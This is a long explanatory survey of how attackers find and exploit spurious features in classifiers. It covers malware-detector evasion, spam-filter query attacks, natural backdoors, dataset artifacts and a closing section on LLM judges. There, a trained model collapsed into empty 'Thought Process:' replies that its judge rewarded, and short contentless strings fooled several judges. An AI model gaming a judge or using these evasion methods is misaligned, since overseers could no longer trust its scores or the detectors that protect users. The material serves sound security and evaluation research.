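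When the attributions of the bytes in each region were added up and converted to percentages, the code section had a large share, but the COFF and optional headers outweighed the other sections. MalConv also gave some weight to bytes in the DOS header that are the same in every Windows program and so can't help distinguish malicious programs from benign ones.

To test whether an attacker could use this, the researchers changed only the bytes in the DOS header that Windows ignores. An automated search chose new values using the network's gradients, and 52 of 60 malware samples evaded detection. The DOS header was convenient to attack because these changes could not break the program, even though it did not have the largest share of the attribution. The researchers note that a human expert could replace the altered header with a normal one. A detector that did this automatically before running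 MalConv would presumably block the attack.

*A Comparison of State-of-the-Art Techniques for Generating Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2021) tested three attacks against MalConv on 306 malware samples. The attack that edits the DOS header succeeded most often, took the least time and needed the fewest changes.

A newer study, *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict the claim that MalConv relies mainly on headers. It applied integrated gradients to MalConv and BBDNN, a deeper network that also reads raw bytes, using 210 malicious and 210 harmless programs. In both networks, about half of the attribution went to the code section, where one would hope to find it.

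| Region of the file | MalConv, harmless | MalConv, malware | BBDNN, harmless | BBDNN, malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOS header | 4.9% | 7.1% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Unused space between sections | 25.7% | 9.1% | 40.8% | 11.2% |
| Code section | 53.9% | 51.1% | 48.0% | 55.3% |
| Data after the last section | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One reason for the difference is that Perasso and colleagues did not measure the COFF and optional headers separately. The regions in the table account for about 67% of MalConv's attribution on malware, and some of the remaining third could be in those headers.

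The two studies also calculated the shares differently. Demetrio and colleagues added up the attributions in each region, while Perasso and colleagues squared them first, which favors regions where a few bytes have very large attributions. Suppose one region has a single byte with an attribution of 10, and another has twenty bytes with an attribution of 1 each. Adding gives the first region a third (10 out of 30), while squaring first gives it five sixths (100 out of 120). Neither calculation is wrong, but someone reading only the percentages could reach opposite conclusions about which region matters more.

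Perasso and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. Their dataset was small, and they did not correct for the fact that larger sections can collect more attribution. The DOS header is a tiny part of a program, so even 5% to 7% of the attribution is a lot.

### Why attribution does not measure exploitability

The earlier attack is just as effective even though the DOS header has a small share of the attribution in the later study. Attribution divides up the model's output for a particular file, using the values the file already contains. An attacker wants to know how the output would change if those values changed, and can write values into the header that no ordinary program has.

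The last row of the table is an even clearer example. Data after the last section received no attribution, perhaps because most of the files were longer than the megabyte that MalConv reads. But Demetrio and colleagues describe an earlier attack that evaded MalConv with high probability by adding bytes at the end of a file. If a file is short enough to leave room within that megabyte, an attacker can exploit a region that was empty when the attribution was calculated.

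A small function shows that the problem isn't limited to missing content. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The first value is smaller all along the line from the baseline to the input, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit and the second value none. But if an attacker reduces the second value from 3 to 0, the output drops from 1 to 0. Another method, the Shapley–Shubik method from economics, splits the credit equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues say preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

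Attribution methods can also credit features that the model doesn't use. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) studies SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods related to Shapley–Shubik. One version, conditional SHAP, accounts for what each feature reveals about the others. Suppose m features all encode the same fact about a file, but the classifier uses only one of them. The paper proves that conditional SHAP gives each feature 1/m of the credit. With five such features, the four unused ones would each get 20%, even though changing them would have no effect on the classifier.

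Attribution can therefore help identify features to investigate, but finding out whether a feature can skew the model requires changing it and running the model again.

### A tag on photographs of horses

In image classification, researchers have often used attribution to find a suspicious feature and then edited pictures to test it. A well-known example comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs for comparing image classifiers. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep neural network with an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of an image. Both did very well on the test set, including on pictures of horses.

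The researchers examined the classifiers with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward from the output and assigns each pixel a share of it. For the deep network, the resulting heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider. For the older classifier, it highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, where a tag named the photograph's source. About one fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that the tag was associated with horses.

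Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's prediction but had almost no effect on the deep network. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari skewed the older classifier, changing its answer from "car" to "horse".

The name "Clever Hans" comes from a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see their faces.

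Looking at heatmaps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed a method that groups similar heatmaps automatically. It showed that the older classifier recognized horse pictures in four ways. One relied on the horse and rider, another on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the source tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones.

The same method revealed a shortcut in the deep network that people had missed when checking its heatmaps by hand. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of other pictures. In airplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an airplane. Changing the type of padding strongly affected its output. A classifier can be unaffected by one spurious feature and still depend on another, so the deep network's immunity to the tag did not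 prove that it was sound.

### Spurious features across ImageNet

The horse tag was a chance discovery in a small collection. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched systematically through ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of pictures. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough, without the object, to make the classifier choose the class. For example, a classifier labels a bird feeder as a hummingbird.

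For each class, a network adds up weighted numbers from its last hidden layer to get a score. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of data varies most, to split that score into parts:

f_k(x) = Σ α_l(x) + c_k

In this formula, f_k(x) is the score of image x for class k, α_l(x) is the contribution of component l, and c_k is a constant. Each component tends to capture a group of training pictures with something in common. For hummingbirds, one component corresponded to the feeder, which was visible in 15% of the training pictures.

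To see what a component had captured, the researchers started with a plain gray image and altered it to maximize that component. If the result looked like a feeder and not a hummingbird, but the network still confidently classified it as one, the feature was probably harmful. They used a network trained to resist small adversarial changes, because an ordinary one would have produced meaningless noise.

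A person then looked at the ten most promising components for each class, along with training pictures and heatmaps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, there were 322 spurious features in 233 classes, nearly a quarter of all ImageNet classes.

Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained the spurious feature but not the object. Several classifiers labeled graffiti as a freight car, eucalyptus plants as a koala, and bees on a feeder as a hummingbird, even though "bee" is one of the ImageNet classes. The freight-car and koala errors would not show up on the usual test set because it has few or no pictures of graffiti without a train or eucalyptus without a koala.

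The team collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features and published them as a dataset, Spurious ImageNet. A model's score is the probability that it rates a genuine picture of the class higher for that class than a picture with only the spurious feature. A perfect model would score 1, and one that could not tell the two kinds of picture apart would score 0.5. The robust network used in the search scored 0.630. More accurate models trained on the same 1,000 classes did better, with VOLO-D5 reaching 0.882. EVA-G, trained on much more data, scored 0.919, and its accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test was 89.8%.

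These scores do not show how often the models would make such mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers chose pictures that at least two of four classifiers had got wrong. But most of the other models were not used to choose the pictures, and they still had trouble with them. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the problem comes mainly from the training data.

Removing the positive contributions of the spurious components inside the robust network raised its score from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ordinary accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. This confirms that the components contributed to the errors. The strongest models improved much less. EVA-G, for example, went from 0.919 to 0.925.

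### Pasting one picture into another

Another approach starts with the mistake an attacker wants and looks for a feature that causes it. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), Casper, Nadeau and colleagues used an image generator to create patches that make a classifier choose a particular wrong class. They adjusted the generator's internal values, rather than individual pixels, so that the patches would contain recognizable shapes. They also penalized patches that looked like the target class, because a picture of a fly would reveal little about why the classifier mistakes bees for flies.

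The patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies contained colored circles. The researchers guessed that the circles were responsible and tested this by pasting a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confident that the picture showed a bee to 97% confident that it showed a fly. This test, which the researchers call a copy/paste attack, is useful because the inserted picture is natural and so is unlikely to contain a hidden pattern that only an optimization procedure would produce.

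A person still had to look at the patches and think of a natural object to try. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated that step in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their method generates ten artificial patches and searches 265,457 natural images for those that produce the most similar activity in the network's last hidden layer. It leaves out images that the network already associates with the target class, tries the 300 closest matches on real pictures and keeps the ten that work best. The researchers knew of nine earlier copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers, and the method found successful patches for all nine.

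They then ran the method on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tended to confuse. Of the 50,000 natural patches it selected, 6.9% worked on at least half of the source pictures. For comparison, they also cut patches from pictures of the target class, and 10.4% of those worked. A patch with no obvious connection to the target was therefore about two thirds as likely to work as one cut from a picture of the target class.

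The training data plausibly explains some of the results. A picture of a cat made the network label envelopes as cartons, presumably because people often photograph cats sitting in boxes. Other results seem to come from how the network represents images. For example, black and white birds made it choose "killer whale".

The attacks were much weaker between unrelated classes. The researchers tried to make ten kinds of clothing look like ten kinds of traffic-related objects, because a vehicle that mistakes a pedestrian for something else could be dangerous. Only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the pictures, although 54% worked on at least one picture. The artificial patches usually worked on more than half. The network was therefore vulnerable, but this search rarely found a natural object that reliably fooled it.

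### Backdoors that nobody planted

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for backdoor triggers in models that nobody had tampered with. They define a natural backdoor as a fixed way of changing inputs that makes the model misclassify most of them as the target class, while a person would still classify them correctly. Their search uses the model and a small set of example inputs, and limits the size of the change.

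The researchers examined 56 models from the internet: 40 that classified images, 14 that processed text and two that analyzed programs. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one ImageNet classifier misclassify 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images as the target class. In a model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, a single everyday word could reverse the answer for 90% of the test reviews.

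Success depended on the type of change. Among 20 models trained on CIFAR-10, patches worked 88% of the time on average, while slightly warping the image worked 31.5% of the time. Replacing half of the picture with part of another one had the highest average, 99.95%, but that result is less impressive because the original label may no longer be correct.

Tao and colleagues suspect that these triggers are spurious features in the sense used here. They built triggers using three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on five others with different designs. Most worked more than 70% of the time, and even the weaker ones worked on about half of the images. This makes it unlikely that the triggers exploited quirks of a single network, as Nakkiran's adversarial examples did. We would also expect this result if the models had learned the same misleading patterns from their shared training data. But the experiment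 varied the models and not the data, so it supports that explanation only indirectly.

Natural backdoors are hard to catch with defenses designed for planted ones. STRIP, which looks for inputs whose classification stays unusually stable when mixed with other images, protected only three of 20 ImageNet models against natural patches that worked on every class. Tao and colleagues think this is because the triggers use features that the model learned normally, which blend in with the features of ordinary images. Retraining a model against newly generated patches worked better. It reduced the success rate of patches from 95% to 27% and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, but it did nothing to stop the half-picture attack.

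Natural backdoors also make tampering harder to identify. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research program on detecting backdoors, warns that a detector may flag a clean model as tampered with because it has a natural weakness. Finding a trigger doesn't show whether someone planted it, though it may be just as useful to an attacker either way.

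## How are they found by someone who sees only the outputs or similar data?

Skylight's researchers had Cylance's model on their own machines. Spammers have no copy of Gmail's filter, but they can open an account, send messages to it and see which ones arrive. They can also collect text that probably resembles the filter's training data. Either method can be enough to find an overweighted feature.

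### Yes-or-no queries

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much an attacker could achieve with test messages alone. Their attacker can submit any input and learns only whether the classifier calls it malicious. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it lets through, and knows which features it uses but not their weights. There is also an ideal input xᵃ, such as the email with the best sales pitch. Departing from it costs

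a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where xᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is the cost of changing it by one unit. Removing the product's name from an advert, for example, would cost more than removing most other words. The attacker wants the cheapest input that gets through, or one nearly as cheap.

Trying every input is impractical, since n yes-or-no features allow 2ⁿ combinations. Lowd and Meek count an attack as feasible only if the number of queries is polynomial, meaning roughly that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features.

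They prove that this is possible for linear classifiers whose features can take any numerical value, and that the attacker can get as close to the lowest cost as desired. The attacker needs to change only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost, because changing the score by the same amount through any other feature would have a higher cost. To compare features, the attacker finds an input near the threshold and measures how far each feature has to move before the answer changes. The proof assumes that the attacker can move a feature as far as necessary, which is often unrealistic.

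Many spam filters use yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears, and these make the problem harder. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given feature can ever change the answer is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. But if every change counts equally, the attacker can still find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The search starts from the legitimate message and treats each difference from the ideal spam as a change. It then drops a change, or replaces two changes with one, whenever the message would still get through.

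The filter from earlier blocks a message when its score reaches 2, so an advert that scores 5 needs added words that subtract more than 3. Suppose the current version has five added words that subtract 0.75 each, and the attacker could also use three better words that subtract 1.05 each. Dropping a word leaves a reduction of exactly 3, which isn't enough. Replacing two words with one better word gives 3.3, so the advert gets through with four added words. Another such replacement would give only 2.85, so the search stops at four. This is one word more than the minimum, since the three better words alone would have worked, and the attacker reaches it without learning any of the filter's weights.

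Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) extended the theory to classifiers that divide inputs into two sets, at least one of them convex (containing the whole straight line between any two of its points). Again, the attacker can evade the classifier with close to the smallest possible change to the input, without reconstructing the boundary. Deep networks generally don't divide their inputs this way, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

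Lowd and Meek tested their method on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labeled. One, a naive Bayes filter, sets each word's weight from how often the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The other, a maximum entropy filter, adjusts all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible. The filters had almost 290,000 features, but after an initial step the simulated attacker could change only ordinary English words from a list of 23,000 or 1,000.

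In more than half of the successful runs, the attacker came within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and the worst result was 50% above it. With the long list, the attack took a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. With 1,000 words, it took between 9,000 and 25,000 queries, and the results were about as good. But 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy failed at the start, because changing words in the body of the email never revealed a feature that mattered.

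### Good words

That search disguises a single message, while Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion study on the same Hotmail data, looked for words that would disguise many messages. It measured how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the currently blocked spam through.

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes: words needed (queries) | Maximum entropy: words needed (queries) |
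|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Taking the first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Searching for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The guesses in the first row were words much more common in news articles or online discussions than in a public archive of spam. Cruder guesses did worse. An attacker needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of the most common English words, and random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because spammers were already adding them to their emails.

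At the same rate of false alarms, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, so a comparison by accuracy would have favored it. But it was easier to attack with queries, and nine words could defeat it. Its most negative weight supplied 63% of the score reduction that a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger preference for small weights. This raised the number of words needed by 60% to 100%, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

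*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) calls the Cylance bypass a rediscovery of this attack.

Guessed words may be less effective against newer text classifiers. *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks* (Liu, 2026) tested a phishing detector that caught 99.7% of unmodified phishing emails. Adding harmless office words changed the verdict 3.8% of the time when they were at the start of an email and 0.7% when they were at the end. A filter that added up word weights would have treated both positions alike. Having a language model rewrite the whole email in a polished professional style changed the verdict more often, 11.7% of the time. Liu seems to have picked the added words because they looked harmless, so the result is weak evidence about words chosen with thousands of queries.

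### A copy trained on leaked scores

An attacker learns much more from a query if the system also shows its score. In the linear filter above, suppose adding one reputable domain lowers the advert's score from 5 to 4.6. An attacker who can see scores learns from one extra message that the domain's weight is −0.4, but one who sees only the verdict learns nothing, because the filter blocks both versions.

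Proofpoint's email security product, Email Protection, exposed such scores by writing them into email headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, the security researchers Pearce and Landers (2019) published code that used the scores to build what they called a "copy-cat model".

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the steps. The researchers sent many emails through the product and collected the scores. They chose a score that seemed to reflect an email's overall safety and usually ran from 1 to 999, with higher meaning safer. Then they trained a neural network to predict that score from the words in the email, ignoring their order. They could examine this surrogate freely on their own machines, and they searched it for words that strongly raised or lowered the score. They used what they learned to write malicious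 emails that got better scores from the real product.

A surrogate for this purpose only has to identify roughly the same influential words as the original model, because the attacker can check the best candidates against the original. In *Zen And The Art Of Adversarial ML* (2021), Pearce says the technique requires only some initial data and the ability to submit inputs and observe outputs. He recommends it "all the time".

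The flaw entered the public list of software vulnerabilities in March 2020, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) reproduces the description. Proofpoint rated its severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10, in *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020). The company said that the engine the researchers had copied detected only spam, not malware, and that the product did not use the engine's interim score directly to block messages. Most customers also had a second engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, but this would help only if an update changed the weights of the words the researchers had found.

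Proofpoint also described two ways to hide the scores. Customers could stop their servers from returning bounce messages for nonexistent recipients, since these replies carried the scores back to the sender. They could also remove the scores from headers, which the company said would not make the product less effective.

MITRE ATLAS concludes from the better scores the researchers' emails received that they bypassed the live system. But an email can score better and still not reach an inbox, and neither MITRE ATLAS nor Proofpoint gives a delivery rate. The case is good evidence that exposed scores let an attacker find influential words, but weaker evidence that the whole product failed. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because the researchers had not attacked the other parts of the system. That is reasonable, but we still don't know how well those parts would have performed.

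An attacker can also train a surrogate without scores. MITRE ATLAS records an attack by researchers on Kaspersky's antivirus software. The software extracted features from files on the user's computer and sent them to a model in the cloud, so the researchers could study the extraction code but not the model. They labeled a collection of files with the product's own verdicts, trained a surrogate on them, and altered malware until the surrogate classified it as harmless. Most of the altered files also evaded the real model.

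### Answering from half of the question

Sometimes the training data, or similar data, is enough to reveal a weakness. A well-known case comes from natural-language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The model shouldn't be able to answer from the hypothesis alone.

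Researchers built SNLI, a large dataset for this task, by showing photo captions to paid online workers, who wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the captions. It got 67.0% right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common class. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text, it got 53.9% and 52.3% right on the two test sets, where always choosing the most common class would score about 35%.

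The workers had left clues, which the researchers call annotation artifacts. To find them, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each class:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ]

The fraction compares how often the word and the class occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose a word appears in 1% of hypotheses, 90% of those hypotheses are contradictions, and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. The fraction is 0.009 / (0.01 × 0.333) = 2.7, so the word is 2.7 times as common among contradictions as it would be by chance. A word that occurs only once would always look like a perfect clue, so the researchers added 100 to the counts to keep very rare words from dominating.

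Negative words such as "nobody" and "never" indicated contradiction, presumably because negating the caption is an easy way to contradict it. So did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. Entailed hypotheses used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Neutral ones often added a reason or purpose, which also made them longer. The writers may have picked up some of these habits from their instructions, which used "animals outdoors" in an example about two dogs running through a field.

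The individual clues were uncommon. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction, but it appeared in only about one contradiction in a thousand. As with the rare image patterns described earlier, a feature can be a strong signal even if it appears in few examples.

Other datasets had the same problem. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), a separate team found that models given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common class on six of ten datasets. Hypothesis-only models did poorly on the dataset introduced in *Adversarial NLI* (2019), where the people writing the examples were trying to fool a model. This fits the view that the clues come from how people write the examples and not from the task.

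### One word for many inputs

An artifact in the data is useful to an attacker only if trained models rely on it. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for single words that would change a model's answer when placed in front of any SNLI hypothesis. Their search needed access to a model's gradients, and they ran it on two models together, ESIM and a decomposable attention model. They then tried the words on a third model, which had the same general design as the second but represented words differently.

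The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for the five best words in each class.

| Right answer | ESIM | Decomposable attention | Third model, not used in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 88.7 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| Neutral | 80.9 | 63.7 | 64.1 |
| Contradiction | 8.0 | 18.2 | 19.4 |

Most of the words the search found had high pointwise mutual information (PMI). The word "nobody" alone made the decomposable attention model label 99.43% of entailment examples as contradictions.

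Wallace and colleagues then took words with high PMI for contradiction directly from the data, without a search. "No", "tv" and "naked" cut the same model's accuracy on entailment examples from 89.46% to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%, respectively. Someone with only the dataset could have found these words by counting.

These numbers probably overstate the fault, because the added word can change the right answer. A hypothesis that begins with "nobody" arguably no longer follows from its premise. Even an irrelevant word might make a careful reader hesitate. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a word found by search cut accuracy on entailment examples from 91.0% to 0.1%, but a word from the random baseline cut it to 0.6%.

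Looking at which wrong answer the model gives is therefore more informative. In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024), a random word most often changed entailment to neutral (score 0.47), and that change could be a sensible response to a confusing sentence. "Nobody" changed entailment to contradiction (score 0.96). The cleanest test would be a word like "tv", which has high PMI with contradiction but doesn't negate anything, but Wallace and colleagues give only the fall in accuracy for that word.

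The attack was less effective on contradiction examples, perhaps because the models associate entailment with a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words. Gururangan and colleagues found that the premise contained every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailments but only 0.2% of the other examples. A single fixed word can't increase the overlap with every premise, so this kind of attack can't exploit that association.

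Counting words also worked poorly on SQuAD, a dataset of questions that a model answers from a given paragraph. Wallace and colleagues built triggers from words that often appear next to answers, but the best was only slightly more effective than inserting the attacker's chosen answer alone. Triggers from a gradient search worked better. The one for "who" questions succeeded 48.3% of the time on the model used in the search, but between 4.2% and 21.9% of the time on three other models.

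### Silence in fake speech

Artifacts can also come from how machines produce data. ASVspoof 2019 is a widely used dataset for training systems to distinguish genuine speech recordings from synthetic ones. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed that the genuine recordings in one of the dataset's two parts usually had longer silences at the beginning and end. Speech synthesizers tend not to produce these silences, partly because developers trim them from the training recordings.

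The researchers trained a small neural network to tell fake recordings from genuine ones using only the length of the silence at the start. It reached up to 85% accuracy and an equal error rate of 15.1%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of genuine recordings rejected, so guessing gives 50%. On two newer test sets from 2021, the same approach had error rates of 19.9% and 17.4%.

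Müller and colleagues then trained four full detectors on the recordings themselves, with and without the silences. The table shows the detectors' equal error rates on the 2019 test set.

| Detector | Silence left in | Silence trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| CNN | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 27.3% |
| RawNet2 | 3.6% | 15.5% |

Without the silences, the first three did worse than the network that measured only the length of the silence. Giving these three the length as an extra input did not improve them. The researchers presume that the three could already extract it from the audio.

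Trimming the silence removes both its length and the faint background noise found in real recordings, which a synthesizer may not reproduce and a detector could legitimately use. But the one-number network received only the length, so length alone was clearly a strong clue.

In the test closest to skewing, Müller and colleagues trained an LSTM on untrimmed recordings and trimmed the silence only from the test recordings. Its error rate rose from 7.4% to 35.3%. An attacker would more likely add silence to a fake, which is easy and leaves the words intact. They did not test that, so their results show that the model depends on silence but not how often an attack would succeed.

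*Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019) had already found that many models exploited silence in the other part of ASVspoof 2019, which contains replayed recordings. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) reported that detectors retrained without silence still struggled with unfamiliar kinds of fake speech because they could use little else, a weakness that had been hidden when silence was available.

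### Why models trained on the same data share a weakness

The speech detectors had different designs, as did the language models, but the models for each task learned from the same labels. Training favors predictive clues that are easy to extract, and most designs can easily extract a single word or the length of a pause. An attacker can therefore find such a clue in the data or in a surrogate model and expect it to work on a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

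Gururangan and colleagues found more evidence for this when they split the SNLI test set by whether their hypothesis-only classifier had been right. Three models that read both sentences scored 92.4% to 93.4% on the examples it got right, but 69.4% to 72.7% on the rest. Some of the gap may exist because the remaining examples are harder for other reasons.

Models trained on the same data don't always share a weakness. The tag on the horse photographs fooled one classifier but not another trained on the same pictures, and the SQuAD triggers were much less effective on some other models. Weaknesses seem to transfer most reliably when the clue is simple and directly associated with the label.

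### What limits this attacker

Bursztein advises companies to delay feedback to attackers and give as little of it as possible, for example by not returning confidence scores. The linear filter above illustrates why this should help. But Lowd and Meek's attacks and the one on Kaspersky used only verdicts, so hiding scores makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Raff and colleagues likewise suggest that a face-recognition service could reduce its risk by answering only "match" or "no match". Neither they nor Bursztein measured how much such changes slow an attacker.

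A company could also make its filter give some wrong answers on purpose. Lowd and Meek doubt this would work, because an attacker can repeat each query and average the answers, while ordinary users suffer the extra mistakes.

The evidence for limiting queries is better. To get past the maximum entropy filter, a spammer needed 149 words with no queries, 20 with about 4,300 and nine with about 69,000. But the limit has to be tight, since more than 60% of the attacks that used fewer queries found 100 good words with under 1,000. Spammers can also divide their queries among many accounts, which they can buy on the black markets mentioned earlier. Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get 10 million emails through, while even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts.

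Not knowing the training data can also hurt an attacker. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks succeeded 100% of the time when the attacker knew everything, but at most 33% of the time when the attacker's knowledge was imperfect. The good-word study found a similar but smaller effect. Words chosen using old Reuters news articles were the best guess against naive Bayes, where the attack needed 112 words, but the worst of the comparable guesses against maximum entropy, where it needed 735. The reverse was true of words from online discussions, where the attack needed 257 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

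The training data can also change after the attacker has studied the filter. Of the two query attacks in Lowd and Meek's experiments, the one that needed fewer queries reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63% for naive Bayes and by 99.8% for maximum entropy. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as before. But the simulated spammer did not then look for new words, and Lowd and Meek say they can only assume, and hope, that companies can retrain filters faster than spammers can find new words.

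## Do large language models and the judges built on them have the same weakness?

Developers often use large language models to grade the answers of other models, because human grading is slow and expensive. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines such a judge as a function, R = P_θ(X, C), where the model P_θ takes one or more answers X and a context C, such as the question and the grading instructions, and produces a verdict R. The verdict can be a score for one answer, a choice between two or a ranking of several.

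Some of these verdicts go into published comparisons of models. Others serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its answers score higher. A judge used this way is called a reward model.

A judge can be skewed if it rates an answer higher because of something that doesn't make the answer better. Researchers usually check judges by measuring how well they agree with human graders. If all the graded answers are ordinary ones, this check can miss the weakness, just as a held-out test set can.

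### A judge that rewarded empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The run trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 30,000 questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference answer and output YES, for a reward of 1, or NO, for a reward of 0.

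During training, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). When given 5,000 new questions, the trained model answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and nearly all the rest with similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of these empty replies as correct.

Nobody had tried to attack the judge. But reinforcement learning makes whatever earns a reward more likely, so it can act as a search for inputs that skew the judge.

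The researchers then tested other judges with ten responses that contain no answer:

- a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon;
- "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution";
- the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

The questions came from five benchmarks. GSM8K has grade-school arithmetic, MATH has harder school mathematics, and AIME has competition problems from 1983 to 2024. Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover a wider range of subjects. The table shows how often each judge accepted a contentless response, averaged over the ten responses. The last column gives the highest rate for any one response on any one benchmark.

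| Judge | Multi-subject | Natural-Reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 57.7% |
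| o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 37.3% |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6% | 16.1% | 8.5% | 23.4% | 3.7% | 54.1% |
| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 6.1% | 9.4% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 87.0% |

Every YES here is a mistake, and the general-purpose judges even had instructions to output NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete. This test is therefore cleaner than the one that put "nobody" in front of a hypothesis, where the added word could change the right answer.

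Some judges did very well on some benchmarks and much worse on others. Claude Sonnet 4 never accepted a blank space on Multi-subject RLVR, but it did so on 57.7% of MATH questions. OpenAI's o1 had an average rate of 0.4% on AIME and 17.6% on the much easier GSM8K. A developer who tested either judge only on the benchmark where it did well could conclude that it was safe.

Averages can also hide a serious weakness. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically for this kind of grading, accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME questions and a blank space on 50.5%. It accepted each of the other eight responses less than 6% of the time.

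### Why the judges accept them

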